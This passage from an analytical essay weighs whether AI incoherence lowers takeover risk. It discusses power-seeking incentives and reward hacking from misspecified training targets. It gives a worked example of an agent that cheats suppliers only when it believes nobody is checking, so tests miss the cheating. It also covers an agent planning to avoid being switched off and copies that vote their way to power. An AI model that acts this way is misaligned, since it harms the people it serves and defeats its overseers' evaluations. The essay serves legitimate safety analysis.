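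Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 argument, which Tarsney quotes, requires less coherence. Carlsmith holds that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", so an agent generally has some incentive to gain power to the extent that it is pursuing a problematic objective. Even an agent that pursues a bad objective for only an afternoon has a reason to gain power that would help it during that time. It doesn't need a utility function that ranks every outcome, so the imprecise preferences that Ajayi and colleagues found wouldn't remove the incentive.

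But an incentive to gain power doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe. The argument also depends on the premises that developers can't be confident of removing the tendency before release, and that a superhuman agent with the tendency would be catastrophic for people. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, partly because it is unclear whether aligning AI agents will be difficult.

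### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's rule is that effectiveness is roughly capability times the fraction of it applied coherently, so a less coherent system can still be more effective. To cancel a tenfold increase in capability, the coherent fraction would have to fall to a tenth of what it was. Everitt and colleagues measured something similar to this fraction when they compared what models achieved with the best their capabilities allowed. But nobody has shown that the fraction falls as fast as capability rises.

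Critics of the hot mess argument say that a superintelligent system might contradict itself more often than a person does and still overpower everyone, just as a large, disorganised army can defeat a small, disciplined one. One commenter added that such a system might not try to become more coherent, because it could achieve more by working directly on its goals. Another compared humanity to an anthill beside a much more capable creature, and argued that the ants' wishes would stop mattering once the creature had some preferences about how things should be.

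Multiplying capability by coherence can also make an incoherent system look safer than it is, because the product measures only the capability that serves a goal and leaves out any harm the rest might do. A system with access to power stations or hospitals could cause a disaster without pursuing any goal.

### Accidents or takeovers

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to have undirected failures of this kind, which resemble industrial accidents. Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2023 that such failures would also be easier to anticipate. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with people's interests, whereas a disorganised one would be visibly unreliable throughout its development.

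One objection is that accidental failures can make up a growing share of all failures without purposeful ones becoming rarer. Suppose a model fails in 10 of 1,000 short tasks, and 5 of those failures are purposeful. On long tasks, it fails in 100 of 1,000, and 10 of those failures are purposeful. The share of failures that are purposeful falls from 50 to 10 per cent, but their number doubles. The number matters more than the share because only one of them would have to succeed for a takeover to happen.

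Another critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal the model pursued would not be consistent across copies or over time. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained to pursue a harmful goal.

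In his reply, he assumes that inconsistency across runs implies inconsistency within each run. On a two-option question, a variance of 0.001 corresponds to about one wrong answer in 2,000 runs, or about 500 in a million. The measure doesn't distinguish a wrong answer caused by a moment's confusion from one that begins a long, purposeful plan. In AISI's July 2026 test, the most serious misconduct was rare but sustained.

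Critics also argue that the measure can miss deception. Sohl-Dickstein answered that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. This is true only if the test includes the circumstances in which the system would act on its real goal. Suppose an agent always cheats its suppliers when it thinks nobody is checking. When it thinks someone is checking, it pays them honestly, except that it misreads one invoice in a hundred at random. Its error-incoherence is 0.99 in a test it recognises and 0 when it believes nobody is checking, so evaluators couldn't predict the cheating from the test score.

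Another criticism is that developers are deliberately training systems to work persistently towards difficult goals. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that better models will act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve, and asks what their remaining failures will look like. Both sides therefore expect capable models to pursue goals well most of the time, which narrows the disagreement considerably. The accident forecast thus gives little reason to expect that a capable system with a wrong goal would fail to achieve it.

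The two sides also disagree about what counts as good evidence. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, because trends in prediction error in small models have often continued in much larger ones. That is a good reason to measure how bias and variance change. But the language-model experiments showed no consistent relationship between size and error-incoherence, so there is no clear trend to extend to superintelligence. One of his coauthors on the paper agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems.

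### When the training target is wrong

The accident forecast also depends on developers training models towards the right target. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = (model's average behaviour − training target) + (training target − intended target)

They call the first part BIAS_MESA, after the mesa-optimisers described by Hubinger and colleagues, and the second BIAS_SPEC, because it comes from a badly specified objective. Suppose a shop owner would do best to charge 100 yuan for a kettle, but the training score also rewards the number of sales, so it is highest at 90 yuan. The figures below compare two models trained on that score.

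| | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 93 yuan | 90 yuan |
| Distance from training target | +3 | 0 |
| Training target's distance from intended target | −10 | −10 |
| Total bias | −7 | −10 |
| Squared bias | 49 | 100 |
| Variance | 100 | 4 |
| Total error | 149 | 104 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The more capable model has less total error, but almost all of its error is systematic. Its bias is larger than the other model's because it has learned the wrong target more accurately.

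Because this second part of bias can outlast the others, Hägele and colleagues think their results make it more important to study badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

This limits how reassuring their forecast can be. Their experiments include science questions with one correct answer, which are much easier to score than a year of running a business. Advanced agents will do more work that is hard to score, and the same theory predicts that they will consistently pursue the wrong target in that work.

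The first part of bias may not disappear either. More training on the same levels wouldn't have corrected the CoinRun agent, because pursuing the wrong goal didn't reduce its reward on those levels.

### Learning to gather resources

Training can also produce power-seeking without the agent reasoning that power would help it reach its goals. An agent trained on thousands of simulations like *MerchantBench* could learn to accumulate money because doing so had always raised its score.

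Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent is a small example of this. Keys were originally useful for opening chests, but the agent learned to seek them for their own sake.

The objection that developers don't choose rewards at random is weaker here, because a deliberately chosen reward can produce this behaviour. The agent also doesn't need to be as coherent as Tarsney assumes. It could have several unrelated habits and no overall goal, as long as the habit of gathering resources was active in most situations.

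However, such a habit would probably be less adaptable than planned power-seeking. The agent that hoards keys has no reason to prevent someone from switching it off unless training rewarded that too. A planner could work out without that training that being switched off would stop it from getting more keys. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that habits and planned goals might be related, because rewards could give a capable agent new internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

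### Many imperfect copies

Companies can run thousands of copies of one model, and a group of copies may behave more coherently than any single copy. If the copies combined their decisions the way Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers, their random mistakes would tend to cancel out and any shared goal would remain.

The Pac-Man example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose eleven copies of an agent have the same randomly chosen goal, and each copy chooses at random half the time. If they decide by majority vote, they take the two-outcome path about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for one copy and 67 per cent for an agent that makes no mistakes.

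Inconsistent goals across runs might make a group of copies seek power more reliably than any single copy would. Suppose each of the eleven copies draws its own goal at random and votes for the path that suits it best. Each has a two-thirds chance of preferring the path with two outcomes, which keeps more options open, so the majority chooses that path 88 per cent of the time. Similarly, friends who can't agree on what to eat may all vote for the street with the most restaurants.

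These calculations assume that the copies vote honestly and make independent mistakes. Copies that read the same messages may repeat one another's errors, as could have happened among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the copies act separately instead of voting, the others can't outvote one that makes a mistake, such as deleting a customer's records. Copies with different goals would also have to decide what to do with any power they gained. If they couldn't agree, they might use up their resources competing with one another.
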